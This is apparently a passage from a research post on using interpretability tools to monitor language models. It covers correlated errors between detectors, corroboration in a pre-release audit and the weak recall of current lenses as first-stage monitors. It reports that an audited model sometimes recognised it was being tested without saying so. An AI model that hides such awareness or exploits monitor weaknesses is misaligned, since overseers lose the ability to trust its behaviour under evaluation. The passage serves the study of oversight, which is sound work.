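Two detectors that read the same hidden states are likely to share errors. A story about a con artist could put "fraud" in a lens's readout and also raise a deception probe's score. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders to give correlated results because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, and so treats their agreement as only some corroboration. Removing the lens's directions is not a fully independent check either. Nanda points out that removing the directions for words such as "fake" may simply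 stop the model from writing those words, which would reduce the number of runs in which it mentions a test.

A check that uses other evidence is less likely to fail on the same cases. It could examine the model's actions, change the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes, or search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something like this in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Their decoder suggested that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it, and they used independent methods to corroborate that and other findings.

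Audits suit this combination because a person can choose a different check for each lead. Continuous monitoring needs an automatic check, and the first detector must discard most harmless traffic but few bad responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses this design to detect jailbreaks. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute.

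Current lenses may be too weak for the first stage. The Jacobian lens had a median AUROC of 0.717 for evaluation awareness. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, it would have to flag about 68% of harmless responses to reach a recall of 90%. The second check would then examine roughly 680,000 of every million harmless responses. To keep false alarms to 100, the second check could wrongly flag only about one in 6,800 of these, which is nearly as selective as a strict monitor working alone.
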